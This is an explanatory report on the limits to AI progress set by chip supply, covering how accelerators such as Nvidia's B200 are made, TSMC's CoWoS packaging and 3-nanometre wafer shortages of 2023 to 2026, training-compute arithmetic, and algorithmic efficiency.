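# Chip supply, fabrication capacity and algorithmic efficiency as limits on the pace of AI

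## How AI chips are made and how compute and algorithms combine

Modern AI models run on specialised chips, whose calculating capacity is usually called compute. Developers use it to train models, test ideas for the next ones and answer users. They measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training a large model takes several trillion trillion FLOP. A few companies make nearly all the chips, in factories that take years to build. Researchers can do more with the same chips by finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. The pace of AI therefore depends on both chip supply and better algorithms.

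### From design to data centre

AI accelerators are chips designed for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia leads the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* estimates Nvidia's share at 80 to 95 percent, but excludes Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) because Google rents them out instead of selling them. That omission matters more now, because Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research institute Epoch AI. Those TPUs had the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. AMD and Amazon also design accelerators.

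Nvidia's B200, the example used here, belongs to the Blackwell generation, which had largely displaced its predecessor in Nvidia's production by the end of 2025. Nvidia's engineers start from performance requirements, develop an abstract model of the circuit, and use design software to turn it into a physical layout. For a leading AI chip, this takes a year or longer. The layout has to suit a specific process node (a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres) because the designers work from technical data that the factory supplies. The B200 uses TSMC's 4NP process, part of its 5-nanometre family.

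The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node production. A fab, or chip factory, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and expose it to ultraviolet light using a photomask, which acts like a stencil for one layer's pattern. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, etching removes the material under the gaps, and the machines then wash off the remaining coating. Other steps implant substances that change the silicon's electrical properties, polish the surface or lay down metal wiring, and the cycle repeats through hundreds of steps. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that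 print with it.

The finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, which machines cut apart into rectangular dies. A B200 needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. A wafer of about 70,700 square millimetres could hold at most 88 such dies, and holds fewer in practice because rectangular dies leave unused space at its round edge. Many of the dies also fail. Epoch AI takes 60 percent as the most likely yield (the proportion that work) for dies this large, within a range of 40 to 70 percent. At a 60 percent yield, a wafer that costs about $17,000 gives enough good dies for at most 26 B200s.

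A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. HBM is a stack of memory dies joined by vertical electrical connections through the silicon. It comes from different factories and firms than the processor: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100.

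Packaging joins the processor dies to the memory, and TSMC dominates this step too, with a method it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring whose connections are shorter and far denser than ordinary packaging allows. If a package fails its tests, the good dies and memory in it are lost too. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that such losses add about $1,000 to the cost of each B200. It puts memory at $2,900, packaging at $1,100, and the processor dies, which do all the calculating, at less than 15 percent of the total.

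By the same estimate, Nvidia's gross margin at chip level is about 80 percent, so its chips sell for roughly five times what they cost to make. Nvidia would still want wafers or memory if a supplier charged much more for them. When output falls short of demand, the likely reason is that some factory has no more capacity to sell.

These steps take months even when every factory has spare capacity. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the logic (processor) dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships. The memory has to be available when packaging begins. These are typical durations and can vary. In a related dataset, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks for logic, counted from when the wafer is complete.

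Chips still have to be installed after they ship. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips on boards and trays to manufacturers who build them into servers, and the servers go into data centres with their own networking, cooling and power supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets) for a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and estimates that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning one. Epoch AI allows one or two quarters between a chip's delivery and its first work. Together with the 16 weeks, this means that an accelerator entering service today was a wafer in Taiwan about seven to ten months ago.

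That is the time a chip takes to pass through existing factories. The lead time for new capacity, from the decision to add it to the first useful output, is much longer, and for a new fab it is years. Laboratories therefore have to order early. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

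### What a laboratory does with its chips

An AI laboratory uses compute mainly for experiments, final training runs and inference. The experiments come first and include trial runs at various scales, tests of new methods, the generation of synthetic training data, and the training of whole models that the company never releases. The final training run produces the model that the company does release. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers.

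Public discussion of what a model cost to train usually concerns the final training run, which is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It separately estimated that the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the end of March 2025 cost about half a billion dollars in total. It based this estimate on cluster size and run length for GPT-4.5, and on estimated FLOP for the other models.

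The OpenAI estimate is weak evidence on its own because it covers one company in one year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than operations performed. The final run's share of operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs or after a crash more often than a well-tuned final run does.

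The split between research and customers varies too. At OpenAI it was roughly even in 2025, after research took the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leaned further towards research in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's stock-market filing that serving customers took at most 27 percent of a compute bill of $8.95 billion, and that training, research and internal use took at least about two thirds. These categories have become blurred. When Anthropic's own staff run Claude, the chips are doing inference, but the cost counts as R&D. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers, also consists largely of inference.

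Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and reports in its filing that customers want more than the pool can supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that the company schedules training around the hours of peak use. A laboratory that runs short of chips can therefore shift some compute to its final training run from other work. If that run takes a tenth of R&D compute, the laboratory can double it by cutting all other R&D compute by about a ninth. The largest models could keep growing for a while after the supply of chips had slowed, but the laboratory would run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

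### Counting the operations in a training run

A standard approximation gives the compute of a training run for a language model:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens the model reads during training. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

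For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, C is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Compute can also be calculated from the hardware, as the number of chips times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that peak the run achieves, times the duration. Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a variant of the H100, and assume that the main phase of training achieves between 15 and 35 percent of it. At 25 percent, the example needs about 6.7 million chip-hours, or about four weeks on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, near the middle of their price range, the run would cost about $13 million. Across their full ranges for price and the fraction of peak speed achieved, the cost would be between $7 million and $34 million.

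Developers have increased several of these terms at once. Epoch AI, in an analysis cited by Grunewald and Phenicie, attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27 percent to better chips and 33 percent to longer runs. Longer runs need no extra chips, but a company that wants to release a model every few months can't keep lengthening them.

Inference skips the backward pass, so reading or writing a token takes about 2N operations, a third of what training on it takes. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio. The model in the example would have to process 30 trillion tokens for its users before inference used as much compute as the final training run.

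The formula is a rule of thumb, and people have not always agreed on what to put into it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that two of the field's founding studies counted parameters differently, one of them leaving out the layers that represent the vocabulary and the position of words. A more basic limitation is that C counts operations and is silent on how good the resulting model is. For that, researchers fit scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a power of compute:

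L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.057

where C_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.057, or 0.88, a reduction of about 12 percent. The exact exponent belongs to the models and methods of 2020. The shape of the curve is what made the field think in multiples: each further improvement of the same proportion takes another tenfold increase.

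### Effective compute

The constants in a scaling law hold for a given way of building and training models. Find a better way and the same loss takes fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and effective compute puts it on the same scale as hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency here is relative to a reference year, in which it equals 1. If better methods achieve the same result with a third of the operations, efficiency is 3, and a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to one of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the reference year's methods.

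Because the two terms multiply, so do their growth rates. Suppose that training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times. Effective compute then grows 15 times in one year and 225 times in two, which means that it doubles about every three months. Now let the growth of physical compute fall by half, to 2.5 times a year. Effective compute still grows 7.5 times, and keeping it at 15 would require efficiency to improve 6 times a year instead of 3. If physical compute stopped growing altogether, efficiency would still deliver its factor of 3, provided that it kept up its pace. (These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic. Estimates of the actual rate of algorithmic progress differ a good deal.)

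That proviso is the weak point, because the formula treats compute and efficiency as independent, as though researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate however many chips they had. Epoch AI gives two reasons to doubt this. Testing whether a new method works at scale takes a lot of compute, so a laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Some innovations, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also save proportionally more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Efficiency therefore depends partly on compute, and slower growth in the chip supply would also slow the efficiency gains that are supposed to compensate for it.

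Still, efficiency can jump without new hardware. Around September 2024, developers worked out how to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with GPT-4.5, which it assumes needed about $200 million of pre-training (the long first phase, on large amounts of text) and $2 million of later training. It estimates that the new methods would have given equal performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training, a nearly tenfold gain on the final training run. Epoch AI cautions that the total cost of developing a model may not have fallen, because the experiments needed more compute, so even this case doesn't show efficiency improving independently of chips.

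Demand already appears to be growing faster than supply. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, whereas OpenAI's own computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. One company can outgrow the market by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held roughly 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking a larger share could increase their combined compute at most three- to fivefold. After that, their physical compute can grow only as fast as the factories' output allows. If chip supply grows more slowly than demand, how much of the difference can efficiency make up?

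## The packaging shortage of 2023 to 2025

When demand for AI chips took off, packaging was the first production step to run short. Demand for TSMC's CoWoS packaging has exceeded supply since 2023, according to *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. TSMC increased its packaging capacity nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But its managers said in October 2025 that they would still be working to narrow the gap with demand in 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

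### Several dies in one package

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure, which is called the reticle limit (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, 2026). Each of the B200's dies measures about 800 square millimetres, so Nvidia had almost no room to enlarge them. Instead it put two dies in one package with eight stacks of HBM, and all these parts have to exchange data fast enough to work as a single chip.

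The name chip-on-wafer-on-substrate follows the order of assembly. TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks on a silicon wafer that carries wiring, cuts the wafer into interposers, and attaches each one to a substrate, the base that connects the package to a circuit board. Vertical connections through the interposer link the dies and memory to the rest of the system (TecnoAndroid, *TSMC CoWoS*, 2026).

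An HBM stack covers about 121 square millimetres, so an accelerator with eight stacks and two dies needs about 2,570 square millimetres of interposer, three times the reticle limit. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 27 interposers of that size. An accelerator with one die and four stacks would need half the area. The shortage began before Blackwell because Nvidia's single-die H100 already depended on CoWoS to connect its memory. Blackwell's move to two dies then used more of each packaging wafer per accelerator, just as orders were growing.

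Blackwell also needed a newer variant, CoWoS-L, while the H100 and most rival accelerators used the more mature CoWoS-S. Fewer CoWoS-L packages passed their tests at first, and Epoch AI reports that a mask change fixed this only in late 2024.

### Estimating who used the supply

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on year-end figures from TrendForce and the trade site SemiWiki: 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month in 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 in 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025. Going by the midpoints, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. To see whether packaging held back AI chips more than other components did, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to the four largest designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

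The calculation starts with the number of chips of each type sold in a quarter. Companies report revenue for whole business segments, so Epoch AI estimates this number by dividing revenue by estimated prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it then adds unsold chips. Nvidia, for example, wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. At the estimated production cost, that is 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which had used wafers, memory and packaging without bringing in any revenue.

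Next comes what each chip consumed:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Logic wafers = chips ÷ (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas to account for the parts lost in failed packages.

Epoch AI then allows for the roughly eight weeks between packaging and sale. It counts two thirds of the packaging and memory towards the quarter before the sale, and one third towards the quarter of the sale.

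The last step compares this consumption with total supply. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process node by an estimated wafer price and scales the result up to include other manufacturers. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 worldwide if TSMC had 90 percent of the market. For packaging, Epoch AI assumes that capacity changed at a steady rate between the year-end figures and adds up the monthly totals. For memory, it starts from Micron's statements about the size of the HBM market. Since most of these inputs are uncertain, it repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reports the median.

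A hypothetical order for one million B200s illustrates the comparison. Suppose that 16 packages fit on a wafer, because the round edge wastes space, and that 90 percent of them pass testing. The die yield of 60 percent and the memory cost of $2,900 per chip come from Epoch AI's cost estimates.

| Component | Needed for one million B200s | Supply for chips made in 2025 | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
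| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | at least 42,000 | 3.2–3.5 million | just over 1% |
| CoWoS wafers | 69,000 | 580,000–625,000 | 11–12% |
| HBM | $3.2 billion | $31.6 billion | 10% |

The order needs broadly similar numbers of logic and packaging wafers, but the world made more than five times as many logic wafers as packaging wafers. Eight such orders would have used about 90% of the year's packaging and 10% of its advanced logic.

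Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers. Its related dataset, which uses somewhat different timing assumptions, puts the shares at 87 percent for CoWoS, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic.

### Why packaging and memory were the limits

Makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the remaining logic wafers. AI chip designers could outbid them, so Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in those years. Almost none of the packaging capacity went to other buyers, so making more accelerators required more packaging lines.

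CoWoS packaging and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, so AI chip designers would account for most of the sales even in a glut, and a high share alone doesn't prove a shortage. For packaging, however, Epoch AI measures consumption against capacity instead of sales, so the share also indicates how full the lines were. The four designers used 98 percent of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025, while their share of HBM climbed to 97 percent by the fourth quarter. Packaging was probably the tighter limit at the start of 2025 and memory at the end.

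The 14 to 17 percent of packaging left over wasn't necessarily idle. Other designers may have used some of it, some lines were still starting up, and part of it may be error in the estimates. Not every customer could use every line, either. According to Epoch AI, stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed scarce, which would explain why TSMC still described its packaging as tight that October.

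The quarterly figures need the most caution. In a meaningful share of the random draws for the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used more packaging than existed. This almost never happened in the draws for the full year. The annual figures could still be wrong, since die sizes, yields and packages per wafer are all estimates. Epoch AI also has no inventory data for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates what they used.

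Outside estimates are mostly close. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI estimated 187,000 CoWoS wafers and the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, where Epoch AI estimated 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers. If the analysts rely on the same industry sources, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, errors of this size could change the packaging share by several percentage points, or even ten, and it would remain far above the share for logic.

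### How the shortage eased

Packaging capacity can grow quickly by the standards of chipmaking. An interposer is mostly wiring, and making one doesn't require the most advanced process node. UMC and Vanguard, two Taiwanese foundries that make no leading-edge logic, supply interposers. Packaging tools used to arrive within three to six months of an order, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. For leading-edge chips, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei puts the time needed to develop the technology and product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production at more than five years. (That figure includes research, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

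Packaging is also cheaper to expand. TSMC set its 2026 capital expenditure at $60 billion to $64 billion in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It allotted 70 to 80 percent to advanced process technologies and only 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

Customers who couldn't get enough packaging from TSMC had alternatives. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor package and test chips for other firms, and TSMC has passed some CoWoS work to them. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China when it expected export licences. Intel offers a different method, EMIB, which connects the parts with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of one large interposer under all of them. Amazon has adopted EMIB to some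 degree for its Trainium chips, and Google for its TPUs.

Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS in March 2026 as "tight but easing", and they attribute the easing partly to a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers. Accelerators were moving to these wafers, which had become scarcer than packaging, and TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for dies it couldn't make.

### Tight again in 2026

The shortage eased only briefly. In July 2026, when asked about EMIB-T, the newest version of Intel's packaging method, Wei said that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the competition. TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers, and it can sell more of them if Intel packages some of the chips. In October he hinted that TSMC would help customers who chose EMIB-T and then couldn't get enough of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company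 Could Back Up Customers*.

Chiam and colleagues may still have been right in March, because TSMC's view of demand changed quickly. By July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, Tom's Hardware reports. Delivery times for tools have reportedly stretched to as long as eight months, and TSMC has stopped holding out for discounts so that its tools arrive on time. Testing has also slowed output, because a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor.

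TSMC is also considering raising CoWoS prices by 10 to 20 percent, according to a China Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026). TSMC hasn't confirmed this. A 20 percent rise would add $220 to the $1,100 of packaging in a B200, too little to make customers order fewer chips.

TrendForce expects the severe shortage to begin to ease slightly by 2027, as orders move to other suppliers and TSMC expands CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent. In October 2026, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that demand remained strong and that the company would ensure sufficient capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

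Estimates of future capacity range from about 106,000 to more than 130,000 wafers a month for 2026, and from 200,000 to 227,000 for 2027. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求* cites analysts who expect TSMC to reach 260,000 by the end of 2028. They expect ASE, Amkor and others to have the equivalent of 110,000 by then, and Intel's EMIB-T to provide 15,000 to 20,000 in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Outside suppliers could thus add capacity equal to more than half of TSMC's own, but most of it is two years away. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will also make interposers for TSMC under a $2 billion contract, with production due to ramp up in the first half of 2028.

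These forecasts are in wafers, and the number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the number of wafers if packages keep getting larger. TSMC already mass-produces packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans to reach 14 times in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 14 interposers of the current maximum size, or five of the 2028 size. A larger package holds more dies and does more computation, but it also needs more logic wafers and memory, which have since become scarce too.

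## The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers and TSMC's new factories

In 2025, AI chip designers could still get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers. That became much harder in 2026, when the main accelerators all moved to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre node. TSMC had no spare N3 capacity and could not add any quickly.

### Four designers on one node

TSMC first earned revenue from N3 in 2023. Chiam and colleagues report that the first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. The simpler N3E needed far fewer EUV layers and cost less. For the first few years, most N3 wafers went into phone and PC processors for Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel.

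Small dies suit a new node better than large ones. If defects are scattered randomly across a wafer and 60 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies have none, about 94 percent of 100-square-millimetre dies will have none. This helps explain why most accelerators moved to N3 later than phone chips did. Once yields had improved, AI chip designers had a strong reason to move, because their dies were already close to the largest size a lithography machine can print and a denser node let them fit more circuitry into the same area.

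Google moved to N3 early, with its TPU v7 in production during 2025, and the TPU v8 uses the same node. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell, made on the older 4NP process, to Rubin, made on N3, although Blackwell still ships in larger numbers in 2026. Amazon's Trainium3 entered production early in 2026, with most of its output due in the second half of the year. AMD already used N3 for its MI350X, and its MI400 combines N3 dies with compute dies on N2, the 2-nanometre node. Each company followed its own product schedule, but their combined orders jumped suddenly.

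Other data-centre chips added to the demand for N3. Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin, uses N3, and so do the newest network switches. In TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said that AI agents had revived demand for general-purpose processors in data centres. TSMC makes these processors on the same leading-edge lines as accelerators, so it now has to work out with its customers how to divide wafers between the two.

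### How much of N3 goes into AI chips

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its models of the chip industry, forecast in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, with the rest going to phones and other processors. The forecasts are based on private data, and the firm has a commercial interest in shortages because clients will pay to understand them.

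TSMC's accounts are consistent with this. TSMC (2025) reported that N3 brought in 23 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the share was 33 percent, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). TSMC's total revenue grew 41 percent in dollars over the same period, so its N3 revenue roughly doubled. Phones fell from 32 percent of total revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing rose from 55 to 68 percent. High-performance computing includes much more than AI, so the accounts can't confirm the 60 percent figure.

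Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is much lower, at 12 percent, mainly because it uses a larger denominator. Epoch AI divided by the world's output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, in a year when Nvidia's main chips still used the 5-nanometre family. SemiAnalysis's figure is for a year later. It divides by N3 output alone and counts processors and network chips as well as accelerators. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for late 2025, TSMC makes about 1.6 million N3 wafers a year. Sixty percent of those would be 960,000 wafers, less than a third of the total Epoch AI used as its denominator.

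If the SemiAnalysis forecast is right, AI chips will get over 40 percent more N3 wafers in 2027 even if TSMC adds no capacity, because their share will rise from 60 to 86 percent. Taking the remaining 14 percent would increase their supply by at most another 16 percent, and after that it could grow only as fast as TSMC's N3 output.

### Taking wafers from phones

TSMC already gives AI customers priority over phone makers, according to Chiam and colleagues. Accelerators have larger dies and more complex packaging, so they bring in more revenue per chip, and they account for most of TSMC's growth. Phone makers had placed their orders for 2026 expecting sales to grow by a few percent. Higher memory prices then made phones more expensive, and by March there were signs that sales would instead fall by more than a tenth. Each N3 wafer that a phone maker gives up could go to an accelerator.

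SemiAnalysis estimates phone orders at 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If phone makers gave up 5 percent of these, the 21,850 wafers would be enough for about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more TPU v7s. In a more extreme case, they would give up 25 percent, or about 109,000 wafers, enough for about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. The larger case implies six to seven Rubins per wafer, so the Rubin figure for the 5 percent case is probably closer to 140,000 before rounding.

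That is a surprisingly low number of Rubins, given that a wafer can yield up to 26 B200s at a 60 percent die yield. Lower yields on a newer process might explain some of the gap. Some of the N3 wafers in the model may also go to the Vera processors and switches in each Rubin system.

Even so, the gain is modest, since another 0.3 million TPUs would equal about five weeks of Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging, which are both scarce.

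Phone makers may not give up many wafers either. In January, Wei said in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that his customers sold mostly high-end phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices, and that their forecasts remained healthy. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC's phone revenue fell 4 percent in the second quarter but rose 10 percent in the third. Some of that rise may have come from phone chips made on N2, which would leave N3 wafers free.

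### From cloud spending to a new fab

Most orders for AI chips begin with the capital expenditure of cloud companies such as Google and Amazon. When customers want more computing power, these companies raise their budgets for data centres and servers. They then buy accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, or order chips of their own design, and the chip designers order wafers from TSMC. Analysts' forecasts of Google's capital expenditure for 2026 roughly doubled, and Chiam and colleagues argue that the big cloud companies would spend still more if they could get the chips.

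A cloud company therefore usually buys from one of TSMC's customers, but the cloud companies have begun asking TSMC for capacity directly. When Wei asked them whether electricity would delay their data centres, they answered that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

TSMC compares its customers' forecasts with its own estimate of the market, and it starts working with them on a product at least two to three years ahead. Wei said in July that he believed each customer individually, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several designers may be counting on winning the same business, which would make their combined forecasts too high even if each is sincere. TSMC also sends teams to the United States to check progress on data-centre construction and power supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積前進德州 魏哲家證實已派團隊評估設廠*.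 It wants to be sure that its chips won't end up in a warehouse.

To expand, TSMC needs more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues identified this space as the immediate limit on N3 production and expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. Extra spending can't increase wafer output until there is a finished building for the tools. Engineers then install the tools, test the process and gradually raise output.

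TSMC's capital expenditure rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it set a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. In April it pointed to the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, which it kept in October. It spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months, so meeting the budget would require spending $19 billion to $23 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $13.84 billion in the third. Unless a lot of equipment arrives late in the year, TSMC will spend less than it budgeted.

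The number of wafers will grow more slowly than the spending. Wei attributed part of the July increase to higher tool prices, and N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity. Still, investors expect the increases to continue. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports 2027 spending forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an analyst average of $75 billion. If that average is right, TSMC will spend more in 2026 and 2027 combined than the $101 billion it spent from 2023 to 2025.

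TSMC plans to build 13 fabs for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and another five or six abroad. It used to have four or five under construction at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. Wei said the addition would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no firm schedule. The new logic fabs in that plan are for N2 and later nodes.

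For N3, the dates are clearer:

| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives the dates for Tainan and Arizona, and 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) gives the date for Japan. Focus Taiwan describes the Arizona fab as a 2-nanometre fab, but 聯合新聞網 reports that it will make 3-nanometre chips, which fits TSMC's statement in July that one of its new N3 fabs would be in Arizona.

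These schedules are much shorter than the five to seven years that Wei quotes for a new technology such as A14, the node after N2, because TSMC finished developing the N3 process long ago. The second Arizona fab is a better guide to the delay. TSMC had completed the building by January 2026 and aims to start volume production 18 to 20 months later. It announced the additional Tainan fab in October 2026, at most 20 months before production is due, so TSMC may already have had a site ready.

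When a factory begins volume production, its output is still ramping up, and each wafer takes another seven to ten months to become part of a working accelerator in a data centre. Even the first wafers from Arizona will therefore add little to the world's computing power before 2028.

### Why a foundry builds less than its customers want

A foundry pays for a fab years before it knows how many wafers it will sell. Suppose that a new fab costs $20 billion. If demand stays strong, the fab earns $30 billion over its life after running costs, a profit of $10 billion. If demand collapses, it earns only $5 billion, a loss of $15 billion. The foundry's customers would make $40 billion from the extra chips in the strong case. In the weak case they simply don't order, and lose nothing. (All these numbers are invented for the example.)

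| | Demand stays strong | Demand collapses | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | +$10 billion | −$15 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| Customers | +$40 billion | $0 | +$20 billion |

The customers want the fab however small the chance of strong demand. The foundry wants it only if that chance is high enough to cover the possible loss. With a gain of G in the strong case and a loss of L in the weak one, it breaks even when the probability of strong demand is

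p = L / (G + L)

Here that is 15 / 25, or 60 percent. At even odds, the foundry would be right to refuse, although the fab would bring the two sides a combined average gain of $17.5 billion.

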